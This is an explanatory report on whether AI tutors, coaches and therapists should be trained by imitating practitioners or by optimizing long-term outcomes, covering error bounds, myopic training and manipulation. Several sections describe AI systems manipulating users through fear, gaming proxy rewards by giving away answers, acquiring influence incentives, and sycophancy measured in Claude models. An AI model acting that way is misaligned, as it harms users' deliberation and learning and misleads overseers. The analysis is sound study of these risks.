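# Should AI tutors, coaches and therapists copy skilled practitioners or be trained on long-term results?

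## Two ways to train an AI that is meant to change people

AI tutors, coaches and therapists are programs that talk with a person over weeks or months to help them learn more, cope better or live differently. Most of the new ones run on large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on tutors of this kind and notes that systems like Khanmigo, from the education non-profit Khan Academy, already reach millions of students. It is now easy to build a tutor that talks fluently, but harder to get it to teach. A model rewarded only for correct answers will usually give the student the full answer, whereas a good tutor often holds it back and asks a question. Developers therefore need a different training signal that represents teaching, coaching or therapy. They can base it on what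 skilled people do in such conversations, or on what happens to the student, client or patient afterwards.

Suppose a company runs an AI mathematics tutor for fifteen-year-olds through a school year. By June it has transcripts of every session, older transcripts of human tutors teaching similar students, and the marks from an exam the students sat without help. *Imitation* means training the model on the human tutors' transcripts to respond as a tutor would in each situation, without using the exam marks. This report calls human tutors, teachers, coaches and therapists *practitioners*, and calls each record of what a practitioner said or did in a given situation a *demonstration*. *Outcome optimization* means training the model to make the exam marks as high as possible. The developer links each mark to the conversations that came before it, and training makes the responses that tended to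 precede high marks more frequent, with practitioners' responses serving at most as a starting point.

Researchers have built tutors both ways. Adak and colleagues describe BIPED, a tutor for learners of English whose inventory of teaching moves came from human tutoring sessions. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the results-based approach in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, pairing a chatbot with an algorithm that picks each student's next practice problem. Over five months in high schools, students with the adaptive sequence did better on an unassisted final exam than students with a fixed one. The algorithm chose the problems but not the chatbot's wording, and it based its choices on running estimates of mastery drawn from students' code edits and conversations. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes another tutor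 that selects learning paths for long-term results. Its developers evaluated it on a large dataset from a language-learning platform.

The choice between imitation and outcome optimization depends largely on whether copying practitioners can bring lasting benefits even though the training doesn't aim for them, and on which method is more likely to produce a system that manipulates people.

### The two objectives

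A training objective is a single number that the training procedure pushes down or up by adjusting the model. For imitation the number is a loss, and training pushes it down:

```
L = −(1/n) × [ log p(a₁ | s₁) + log p(a₂ | s₂) + … + log p(aₙ | sₙ) ]
```

Here n is the number of demonstrations. In the first demonstration, s₁ is the situation, which for a tutor would be the problem on the screen and the conversation so far, and a₁ is the practitioner's response. The second demonstration has s₂ and a₂, and so on up to n. p(a₁ | s₁) is the probability the model assigns to the practitioner's response in that situation, and log is the natural logarithm. Logarithms of probabilities are zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. Before averaging, a demonstration adds 0 to the loss if the model gave the practitioner's response a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and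 4.6 if it gave 0.01. For language models, this procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

When practitioners differ, a model gets the lowest loss by making each choice as often as they do. If half of them explain a step and half ask a question, the model explains half the time. The loss formula has no term for what the student did next, so training doesn't favor the choice that works better. Adak and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the form of tutoring but not how to weigh one educational goal against another. Much of the dispute over imitation is about whether a model that learns the form also learns how practitioners weigh those goals.

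Outcome optimization usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards and changes so as to receive more. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the subject, describes the set-up in terms of states (the situations), actions (the responses) and rewards. The goal is the highest expected return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all the rewards. With discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, training pushes up this quantity:

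```
J = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γᵏ⁻¹·rₖ ]
```

The reward after the first response is r₁, the reward after the second is r₂, and k is the number of the last response in the school year. E is the expected value, an average over the ways the year might go given how the model responds and how students react. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, the rewards are simply added up, and when it is lower, each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ.

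For the tutor, every reward before June might be zero and the last one equal to the exam mark. If each session is one step and the exam result comes at step 150, the mark carries about 22% of its weight at the first session when γ is 0.99, and less than a millionth when γ is 0.9.

Training adds all the rewards into one sum, so it can credit a response in October with its share of the mark in June. Working out that share is difficult because, as Adak and colleagues point out, the signal arrives late and the responses that caused it are spread over many turns. A developer can give rewards more often, for instance by scoring every response, but frequent rewards are easier to game as well as easier to learn from. Delayed results reflect actual learning more closely, but they are noisy, and training on them often depends on simulated students who may not react as real ones do.

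### Myopic training

When γ is 0, every term after r₁ disappears. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an engineering college in Indiana, call such a system "myopic", the textbook's word. *Myopic training* scores each response alone and gives it no credit for its later effects. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), describes it as choosing the response with the highest immediate reward in each situation.

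If the exam mark is the tutor's only reward, then under myopic training every response in October earns zero, whether or not it helps the student, so training would not favour a patient question over a finished answer. A developer could instead reward something immediate, such as whether the student solves the current problem, but training would then favour whatever gets that problem solved. Adak and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated students in which raising the immediate solve rate led the tutor to give away more solutions.

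Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that if influencing a person in some way takes at least N steps, a system trained with a horizon shorter than N steps cannot carry out that influence during training. A short horizon therefore prevents both of their examples, teaching someone a complex concept and manipulating someone's preferences. It still allows influence that is rewarded immediately. Their example is clickbait, and a flattering reply in a chat would be another.

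Myopic training cannot by itself optimize for a benefit that appears months later, but it can produce a system that brings one about if the foresight comes from elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues add an approval term to the immediate reward. For this term, an overseer estimates how useful a response will be, without seeing what it led to. Imitation is also myopic, since each demonstration adds its own term to L and no term depends on consequences. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, uses an imitating agent as its prototype of a system with a discount rate of zero. Such an agent never imitates badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier. Its foresight has to come from the practitioners it copies, who may well have asked a question in October with a result in June in mind.

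Myopic training also doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted system. The same essay distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which concerns how far ahead the finished system reasons. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text but still write coherent paragraphs.

### Delayed outcomes and proxies

The June mark is a *delayed outcome*, a result measured weeks or months after the conversation. In therapy the equivalent might be a symptom questionnaire at a six-month follow-up. The mark is also a *proxy*, the quantity that the developer measures and rewards in place of the benefit it stands for. A delayed outcome is usually a better proxy than a satisfaction rating at the end of a session, but it can still improve without that benefit. For example, a student can raise an exam mark by memorizing likely questions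 or taking an easier exam.

Sutton and Barto's chapter illustrates the danger with chess. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces, since it might otherwise find a way to take pieces at the cost of losing the game. Nobody can write down the equivalent of a win for an education or a course of therapy, so the developer has to reward something closer to a subgoal, and the practical question is how reliably that subgoal indicates success.

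Good delayed measurements are also scarce. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 10 measured learning in real people, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Most of the measures developers could optimize today are available sooner than the June exam but track long-term results less closely.

### Manipulation and ordinary influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or therapy chatbot. But such a system could also influence people through *manipulation*, which means changing what a person believes, wants or does by exploiting a weakness or bypassing their reasoning, in a way they would reject if they saw it.

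Suppose a student who is convinced she is bad at algebra gets stuck on an equation. The tutor asks her what would undo the "plus 7", and she finds the step herself. After some weeks of this, she stops believing she is bad at algebra. This is ordinary beneficial influence, because the tutor changed her belief, and perhaps her ambition, through her own reasoning, and she would not object to hearing how it worked.

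Now suppose she is wavering between two courses, and the tutor keeps bringing up how it would feel to fail the harder one until she signs up for the easier one. This is manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists heightening a person's fear to change her choice among everyday manipulative tactics. But if the harder course builds on algebra she has not yet mastered, the tutor can tell her so without manipulating her, even though she may well worry. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, permits appeals to emotion when they are accurate and relevant.

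Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The encyclopedia entry groups most accounts by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. A definition that required manipulation to be hidden would leave out nagging and guilt trips, since their targets usually notice them. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include a graphic warning about smoking. The clause about what the person would reject is meant to avoid both problems. It resembles a test in Anthropic's document, which treats it as a red flag if the person would be upset to learn how the model was influencing them.

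The definition concerns the method and does not require a bad result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that manipulation is always harmful as a process, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, whether or not it also leads to a harmful outcome. A tutor that frightened a student into studying harder could be manipulating her even if she learned more.

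The definition also leaves out intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists intent as one of four dimensions of manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. Intent is hard to establish in a system whose internal planning nobody can readily inspect. Leaving it out matters for comparing training methods, because a model might manipulate without intent, simply by repeating what some practitioner once said. The paper lists imitation of human data, along with optimization on human feedback, among the ways a system can learn manipulative behaviour.

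### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A student is stuck on a problem, and the tutor can make one of four moves.

| Move | How often practitioners use it | True benefit | Later measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the step | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Ask a guiding question | 39% | 6 | 6 |
| Give the answer | 10% | 0 | 3 |
| Play on fear of failure to steer the student to an easier course | 1% | −5 | 9 |

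True benefit is how much the student gains or loses over the following months, in arbitrary units. The later measured score is the outcome the developer records, here the student's end-of-year mark, on the same scale. Imitation uses the practitioners' column, and outcome optimization uses the measured scores. No training method has access to the true benefit.

The score matches the benefit for explaining and asking a question. Giving the answer teaches nothing but still raises the score a little, as could happen if the exam repeats a problem the student has copied out. Playing on fear gets the highest score because marks are better in an easier course, though the student learns less mathematics and thinks less of herself. Practitioners in the example play on fear 1% of the time because not all real practitioners are good, and even good ones sometimes do badly.

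These figures describe one kind of student in one situation, and the advantage of guiding questions over explanations would not hold for every student. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a UK classroom trial in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. The tutors approved most of the model's drafts, but they often had to step in when its guiding questions, though sound teaching, continued after the student had lost patience.

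## The argument that copying can bring lasting benefit without aiming at it

An imitation-trained mathematics tutor earns nothing for the June exam mark. It may still raise that mark, and do so without manipulating anyone, if four premises hold:

1. Practitioners' moves already contain foresight. A teacher withholds an answer in October because of what the student will be able to do in June.
2. A model that matches those moves closely enough reproduces their effects.
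3. The imitation loss contains no term for what happens to the person, so training never strengthens a move because it changed them.
4. Skilled practitioners rarely manipulate.

Premises 1 and 2 support the claim about lasting benefit, and premises 3 and 4 support the claim about manipulation. A reader can accept either claim without the other.

### Foresight in practitioners' moves

When a student asks for the answer and her teacher asks what she has tried so far, the transcript records the teacher's question but not the reason for it. The reason still shaped the question, since a teacher who only wanted to finish today's worksheet would have given the answer. A model that copies the question uses the foresight behind it, even if the teacher can't explain it. The teacher may have learned to ask the question from a textbook or a colleague, and the foresight may have come from whoever first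 noticed that it worked.

It is less clear how much long-range foresight practitioners have. People become good judges when a situation gives them reliable cues and they find out quickly whether they were right. A tutor can see within a minute whether an explanation made sense to a student, but she seldom learns whether the student could still use it a year later. Even if she does, much else has happened to the student in between. Her choices therefore probably reflect more foresight about the next few minutes than about the months ahead.

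Research on therapists supports the same conclusion. A group of researchers, replying to critics in the Psychotherapy Bulletin, argued that therapists with more years of practice neither make better clinical decisions nor get better results, though the researchers did not think this was inherent to the profession. If they are right, therapists don't learn to predict long-term effects just by seeing clients. What therapists do could still reflect knowledge of those effects, because they can follow a method that researchers have tested with follow-ups months later. Premise 1 is therefore better supported for such methods than for habits that practitioners form on the job.

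Practitioners also use foresight to pursue their own goals, whatever those are. A coach who charges by the month may be good at sensing when clients are about to cancel, and a model trained on her transcripts would copy what she does to keep them. The benefit also often depends on several steps taken over time. Withholding an answer in October does little good unless the teacher returns to the topic in November, so the model has to reproduce long stretches of practice and not just single replies.

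### How closely the model has to match them

Researchers call the plainest form of imitation *behaviour cloning*: supervised training on recorded demonstrations, with nothing added. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of its errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound in this form:

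```
C(model) ≤ C(practitioner) + T²·ε
```

T is the number of turns. Each turn is scored from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (as bad as a turn can be), and C is the expected total score over all T turns. ε (epsilon) is the probability that the model's move differs from the practitioner's, averaged over the situations that come up in practitioners' own conversations.

However, the model will not stay in the situations covered by the expert transcripts. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics tutor that makes a small logical slip on its first turn. A real student objects or gets confused, and the conversation no longer resembles the transcripts, in which no tutor made that slip. The model has had no examples of how to recover, so it is more likely to go wrong again.

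The squared term comes from a short calculation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). The probability that the first mistake comes at turn t is ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the model fails on every turn from then on, it loses T − t + 1 turns. The expected loss, summed over every possible t, is about half of T²ε when ε is small. With ε at 1%, a 20-turn conversation loses about 2 turns on average and a 40-turn conversation about 7. If each mistake spoiled only its own turn, the average losses would be 0.2 and 0.4 turns.

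The bound describes the worst case, although Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the cost does grow this fast. Over a school year of 150 sessions with 20 turns each, T is 3,000 and, with ε at 0.01, T²ε is 90,000. The total cost cannot exceed 3,000 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. Premise 2 therefore needs some further reason to expect that errors will not build up.

The squared term does not favour outcome optimization, at least when that relies on simulated students, because Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same shape for the gap between a simulated user and a real one. In both bounds, a deviation at an early turn counts for more than one near the end because it is multiplied by the number of turns left. A developer could avoid the simulator by optimizing on live conversations, but would then be experimenting on real students.

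#### When mistakes are recoverable

Ross and colleagues also prove a much milder bound:

```
C(model) ≤ C(practitioner) + u·T·ε
```

Here ε is the model's error rate in the situations that the model itself reaches. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong move can add to the total loss if a practitioner takes over immediately afterwards. If a good tutor could always repair the damage within three turns, u would be about 3. The total loss over the year of 3,000 turns would then be at most about 90, if the model kept its error rate at 1% in its own conversations.

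To lower that error rate, developers need demonstrations from those conversations. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method, the model acts, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and those answers are added to the training data before the process repeats. A tutoring company could do this by having its human tutors rewrite the model's replies in sessions that went badly. This is still imitation, because no reward depends on what happens next. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate websites, repeats the T² warning for current language models but exempts training of this kind.

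Whether u is small depends on the task. In *PivotOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents on multi-turn tasks, including software engineering. A single mistake could make a run fail, but a few turns of guidance from a teacher model afterwards were often enough to recover it. Many tutoring mistakes are probably as easy to repair, since a tutor can withdraw a confusing hint in the next sentence. But a student who feels humiliated may stop turning up, and a client in crisis may act on one bad reply. No practitioner could repair that harm in a few turns, so the milder bound is least useful for the most harmful mistakes.

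#### When length drops out altogether

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a more favourable result for the logarithmic loss, which is the loss L that language models use. For an expert who always makes the same move in the same situation, they show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

```
J(practitioner) − J(model) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n
```

J is the expected total payoff, R is the largest possible total payoff, n is the number of complete recorded episodes, and |Π| is the number of different ways of behaving that the model could learn. T does not appear in the formula. The proof works because the loss, added up over a whole episode, limits the chance that the model departs from the expert at any point in it. An episode without a departure has exactly the effects the expert's would have had, which is the clearest case of premise 2. For a large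 language model, |Π| is so large that the formula gives no usable number, but it still shows what the growth depends on.

The result holds under three conditions. First, the total payoff must stay within a fixed range however long the episode is. A single exam mark meets this condition, but each episode is then a student's whole year, so n counts recorded student-years, and a company will have far fewer of those than sessions. Second, the model must use the same parameters at every turn, as language models do. Third, the model must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly.

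Real practitioners vary, and this makes them harder to copy. Foster and colleagues find that if half explain and half ask a question, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes instead of twice as many. The number of episodes needed still doesn't depend on their length when the total payoff has a fixed range. When every turn carries its own payoff, though, the number can grow with the square of the length, and they prove that no imitation method avoids this in general. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did not fall further behind as episodes got longer. Their small experiments with text generation gave a similar but less clear result.

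The third condition is the hardest for an AI tutor to meet. A human tutor sees the student frown and remembers what her brother was like in the same class, but neither is in the transcript. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) confirmed that errors grow with sequence length when a model cannot represent the expert exactly. It also showed that, in the worst case, this growth is at least proportional to length for any training objective in the style of next-token prediction.

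Trying to copy something an AI can't reproduce can make it perform worse. In Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an AI learns a video game by trying to pass for a human player. Human players sometimes collect a star, which the AI can't learn to do, so it spends its effort chasing stars and scores badly, although it could have matched human scores by other means. An AI tutor that can't see the student's face would make a similar mistake if it copied "you look puzzled" from human tutors who could.

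#### Long conversations in practice

Two chatbots can respond almost equally well to single messages but differ widely in longer conversations. Anthropic tested several Claude models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. When a single message showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and its late-2025 successor, Opus 4.5, 98.6% of the time. In multi-turn scenarios, the figures were 56% and 86%. The two tests used different scenarios, so the drop does not cleanly measure how errors build up. Deployed chatbots are also not pure imitators, so these results are only indirect evidence about copying.

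Anthropic also tested recovery directly, by having models continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. It did much worse on *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, correcting course in only 10% of a broad set of older conversations. Some of those conversations may have needed no correction, and Anthropic attributes the score partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back.

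OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* also lists long conversations among the places where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported reliability above 95% on long conversations that OpenAI had picked because models were likely to fail on them. So errors in long conversations are a real problem, but developers can reduce them through training and testing. Premise 2 is plausible for one or a few sessions. Whether it holds for a whole year depends mostly on how easily the tutor and student can recover from mistakes.

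### What the loss leaves out

Premise 3 follows from the formula for L, which uses only situations and responses. Suppose each record had a third entry, y, for what later happened to the student, such as her exam mark, whether she dropped the subject, and how she came to feel about mathematics. If someone shuffled the y entries, so that students were matched with each other's outcomes, L would be the same for every possible model, and training would produce the same AI tutor.

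Comparing the two training rules shows the same thing. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the adjustments look like this:

```
imitation:             1  × (gradient of log p(aᵢ | sᵢ))
outcome optimization:  Gᵢ × (gradient of log p(aᵢ | sᵢ))
```

The gradient is the direction to change the model in to make response aᵢ more likely, and Gᵢ is the total reward that followed that response. Imitation gives every demonstration a weight of 1, while outcome optimization gives more weight to responses that came before high scores, whatever caused those scores.

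A training objective has an *influence incentive* if a system can score higher by changing the person who uses it. Carroll and colleagues explain that recommender systems trained on total clicks have one, because such a system can gain by turning a user into someone who clicks more. Imitation has no such incentive, because making a student easier to please or more dependent on the tutor does not lower the imitation loss L.

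The equal weights also have a drawback. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* points out that ordinary behaviour cloning weights every piece of text in a response equally, whether it belongs to the action or to filler. In a reply to a student, only a few of the words may determine whether the tutor gives away the answer. A model could reach a low average loss by getting the pleasantries right while often making the wrong decision.

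A model that copies practitioners can learn to manipulate people even if it is never rewarded for manipulation. If practitioners play on a student's fear in 1% of the demonstrations, training pushes the model towards doing so 1% of the time. The model can also copy a plan that spans several sessions. If a coach spent six weeks wearing down a client's doubts about an expensive course, the model may learn to do the same.

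Results can also influence the product through decisions outside the loss function. A company might keep only the transcripts of tutors whose students renewed their subscriptions, or train five versions of a model and release the one that keeps users longest. The models would still have learned purely by imitation, but the company would have selected for an effect on people. Premise 3 therefore holds for the training step alone, and whether it holds for the product depends on how the company chooses data and models.

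Developers will probably face pressure in that direction. Christiano's *How common is imitation?* argues that the difficulty with scaling up imitation is that it may stop working, rather than that it becomes dangerous, and that developers would then replace or supplement it. If they supplement it with a reward for results, premise 3 no longer applies.

### Whether skilled practitioners manipulate

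Premise 4 is an empirical claim, and neither the loss nor the error bounds can support it. Carroll and colleagues remark that people are generally able to help one another in acceptable ways, even without a theory of how to help someone whose preferences are changing. That matches common experience, but it isn't a measurement. Amanda Askell, a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be “good”* (2026) that people across cultures share some ethics, including a dislike of manipulation. A shared norm gives practitioners a reason to avoid manipulating people, but it doesn't show how often they do avoid it.

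The relevant rate of manipulation is also the rate in the training data, not the rate across the profession. A company that buys transcripts from a sales-driven coaching business will get a different rate from one that records supervised trainee teachers. A company could estimate its rate by having people read a large random sample. If they found no manipulation in 300 responses, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They would also miss manipulation that looks innocent, such as a false claim about how other students are doing.

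With all four premises in place, it is possible to work out what a perfect imitator would achieve in the invented example of the stuck student. It makes each move as often as practitioners do, so its expected true benefit is:

```
0.50 × 4  +  0.39 × 6  +  0.10 × 0  +  0.01 × (−5)
=  2.00   +   2.34     +   0.00     −   0.05
=  4.29
```

The practitioners achieve exactly this average, and playing on fear lowers it by only 0.05. The average is not very sensitive to premise 4 either. If practitioners played on fear more often and made the other three moves less often in proportion, the expected benefit would stay positive until fear made up about 47% of their moves.

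But a rare move that does little harm on average can still reach many people. If this situation came up once in each of 150 sessions and the model chose independently each time, about 78% of students would meet the fear tactic at least once that year. Among human tutors, the same 1% might come mostly from a few bad ones, whose students would have a terrible year while other students never met the tactic. A model that imitates tutors can spread the misconduct of those few across all its students, with each student getting a little of it. Premise 4 therefore has to hold more strictly for a single model that talks to millions of students than for any one tutor.

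### What AI companies rely on

Anthropic and OpenAI both use part of this reasoning, though neither presents it as an argument about training objectives. In its constitution, Anthropic warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest at long-term cost. To avoid this, it wants Claude to draw on humanity's "accumulated wisdom about what it means to be a positive presence in someone's life". It says people generally regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, moralizing as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of care. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and people to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who just wants working code may be happy not to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve may not be.

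This is close to premises 1 and 4. It assumes that common wisdom already contains foresight about what is good for people over years, and that it rules out manipulation. However, this wisdom comes from humanity at large rather than from recorded practitioners, and most of the training does not imitate people. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes Claude using the constitution to write example conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses, as training data for later models. A model trained on the written responses imitates a model that is trying to follow a standard. For sensitive topics, the company also uses reinforcement learning that rewards "appropriate" answers. With advice from in-house experts, it defines "appropriate" through feedback from people and data based on its own view of Claude's ideal character.

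A reward of that kind depends on someone's judgement of the answer, not on what happened to the user later. In this respect it resembles the approval term in Farquhar and colleagues' method. But premise 3 covers it only in part, because a model rewarded for approval can gain by producing answers that merely look good to the people judging them, while imitation training offers no reward for impressing anyone.

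OpenAI's work on mental health conversations comes nearer to copying practitioners. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped in one or more of four ways: writing ideal responses to prompts, analysing model responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, or giving general guidance. The ideal responses are demonstrations if OpenAI trained the model to reproduce them, but the company does not say how much of the training used them. A clinician writing such a response also has no patient and no later sessions to plan for, so it may contain less of the foresight described in premise 1. The ratings and guidance are judgements about responses rather than demonstrations. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, had outside experts review its definitions, and used the guides in training, much as Anthropic uses its constitution.

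Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that skilled practitioners would often give different answers. OpenAI reports no measurements of how users were doing weeks or months later. Anthropic added training data on personal guidance and found that sycophancy in relationship advice fell by half from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. It still considers what good AI guidance is, and how to measure it, to be open questions.

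## Whether imitation caps competence

A common objection to imitation is that a copy cannot be better than the original. For an AI tutor, this could mean that it cannot beat the average practitioner, that it cannot beat the best one, or that it cannot reach the best possible teaching, including methods nobody has tried. There is good evidence against the first claim, mixed evidence on the second and little against the third.

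In the invented example of the stuck student, a perfect imitator scores 4.29, the practitioners' average. The best move in the example is to ask the guiding question, which scores 6, so a tutor who already asks it every time would outscore the imitator by 1.71 points. The example includes only moves that practitioners make, though. A perfect imitator would never make a move they hadn't tried, even if it were worth 8.

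### Copies of expert judges

Practitioners are inconsistent. A tutor who usually asks good questions may give away the answer when she is tired. An AI that copied her usual habits but not her lapses would teach better than she does. Psychologists tested this idea decades ago by fitting a formula to an expert's judgements and using the formula in place of the expert.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses,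 and the typical formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The formula beat the psychologist it came from in 86% of cases, and in 72% when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to those averages reached only 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The best single psychologist reached 0.39, so the typical copy was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on but less accurate than the best one. A formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Copying one psychologist therefore closed about a sixth of the gap between the typical psychologist and the formula fitted to diagnoses, while averaging all 29 closed about two fifths.

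In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes describes his 1971 study of graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. Teaching staff later rated 111 of the students, and Dawes compared those ratings with the admissions committee's judgements and with several formulas based on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Dawes and a colleague also tried 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each score should count for or against a person. They did the same with Goldberg's data.

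| Method | Correlation with diagnosis (861 patients) | Correlation with later staff ratings (111 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The judges themselves | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Formula fitted to the judges | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Random weights (average) | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Formula fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, so its true value could be between about −0.24 and 0.56. The random weights are more informative because they did about as well as the copied ones for the patients and better for the students. The copies' advantage therefore came from being consistent rather than from preserving the experts' fine judgement. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find.

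In the last row, fitting to outcomes gave the best result by a wide margin with 861 patients, but with 111 students it did worse than adding up the scores. A tutor's choice of words involves far more than three or eleven numbers, and each student produces one exam mark a year. Outcome optimization could therefore need very many students before it beats a good rule of thumb.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies of this kind and found that the formulas were more accurate than the judges overall. They found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts. There were exceptions, including a study in which clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests did much better than the formulas fitted to their judgments.

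These are all single judgements about a few numbers, which are much easier to copy than a tutoring conversation. A weighted sum is also too simple to reproduce the errors a psychologist makes on a bad day, so it leaves them out automatically. A large language model trained by imitation learns those errors too, and someone has to remove them.

### Voting

One way to do that is to let several practitioners vote. Suppose three tutors each choose the right one of two moves 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent:

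```
all three right:     0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7      = 0.343
exactly two right:   3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3  = 0.441
majority right:                             0.784
```

If three tutors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each tutor alone. If their errors are independent but each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one tutor. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives the same two conditions for majority voting to help: individuals must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated.

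Most real groups share some mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters such a group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies:

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·γ)
```

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their votes. With γ at 0.2, a hundred tutors are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and no number of tutors is equivalent to more than 5. Even so, a large enough group reaches the right answer as long as the correlation never makes the majority more likely to be wrong than right. The vote fails, however large the group, when most members are wrong together, for example because a whole generation of teachers has learned the same mistaken idea.

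This effect can be strong in AI models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates the error left when an unlimited number of agents vote, each right 80% of the time. With the correlations found between models from different families, 21% to 90% of a single agent's error would remain. Human tutors probably share fewer mistakes than language models do, but they also learn from the same textbooks and training courses.

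### Chess models that outplay their sources

A language model can produce something like a majority vote by itself. When it responds, it draws at random from the options it considers possible, according to their probabilities. A setting called *temperature*, written τ (tau), sharpens or flattens those probabilities:

```
new probability of a move = p^(1/τ) / (sum of p^(1/τ) over all moves)
```

At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves with the probabilities it learned in training. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always picks the most common move in its training data.

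Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict moves in games from the chess site Lichess, using only games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The researchers also proved that when all the players being imitated face the same situations equally often, an exact copy of the group cannot beat its best member, so the improvement depends on lowering the temperature. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where weak players often blunder.

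A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random slips account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not for the difference between 1500 and 2000. The 1500 players' moves were also less varied, at least in the positions common enough to compare. The researchers say their result shows only the removal of errors and is no evidence that a copy can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

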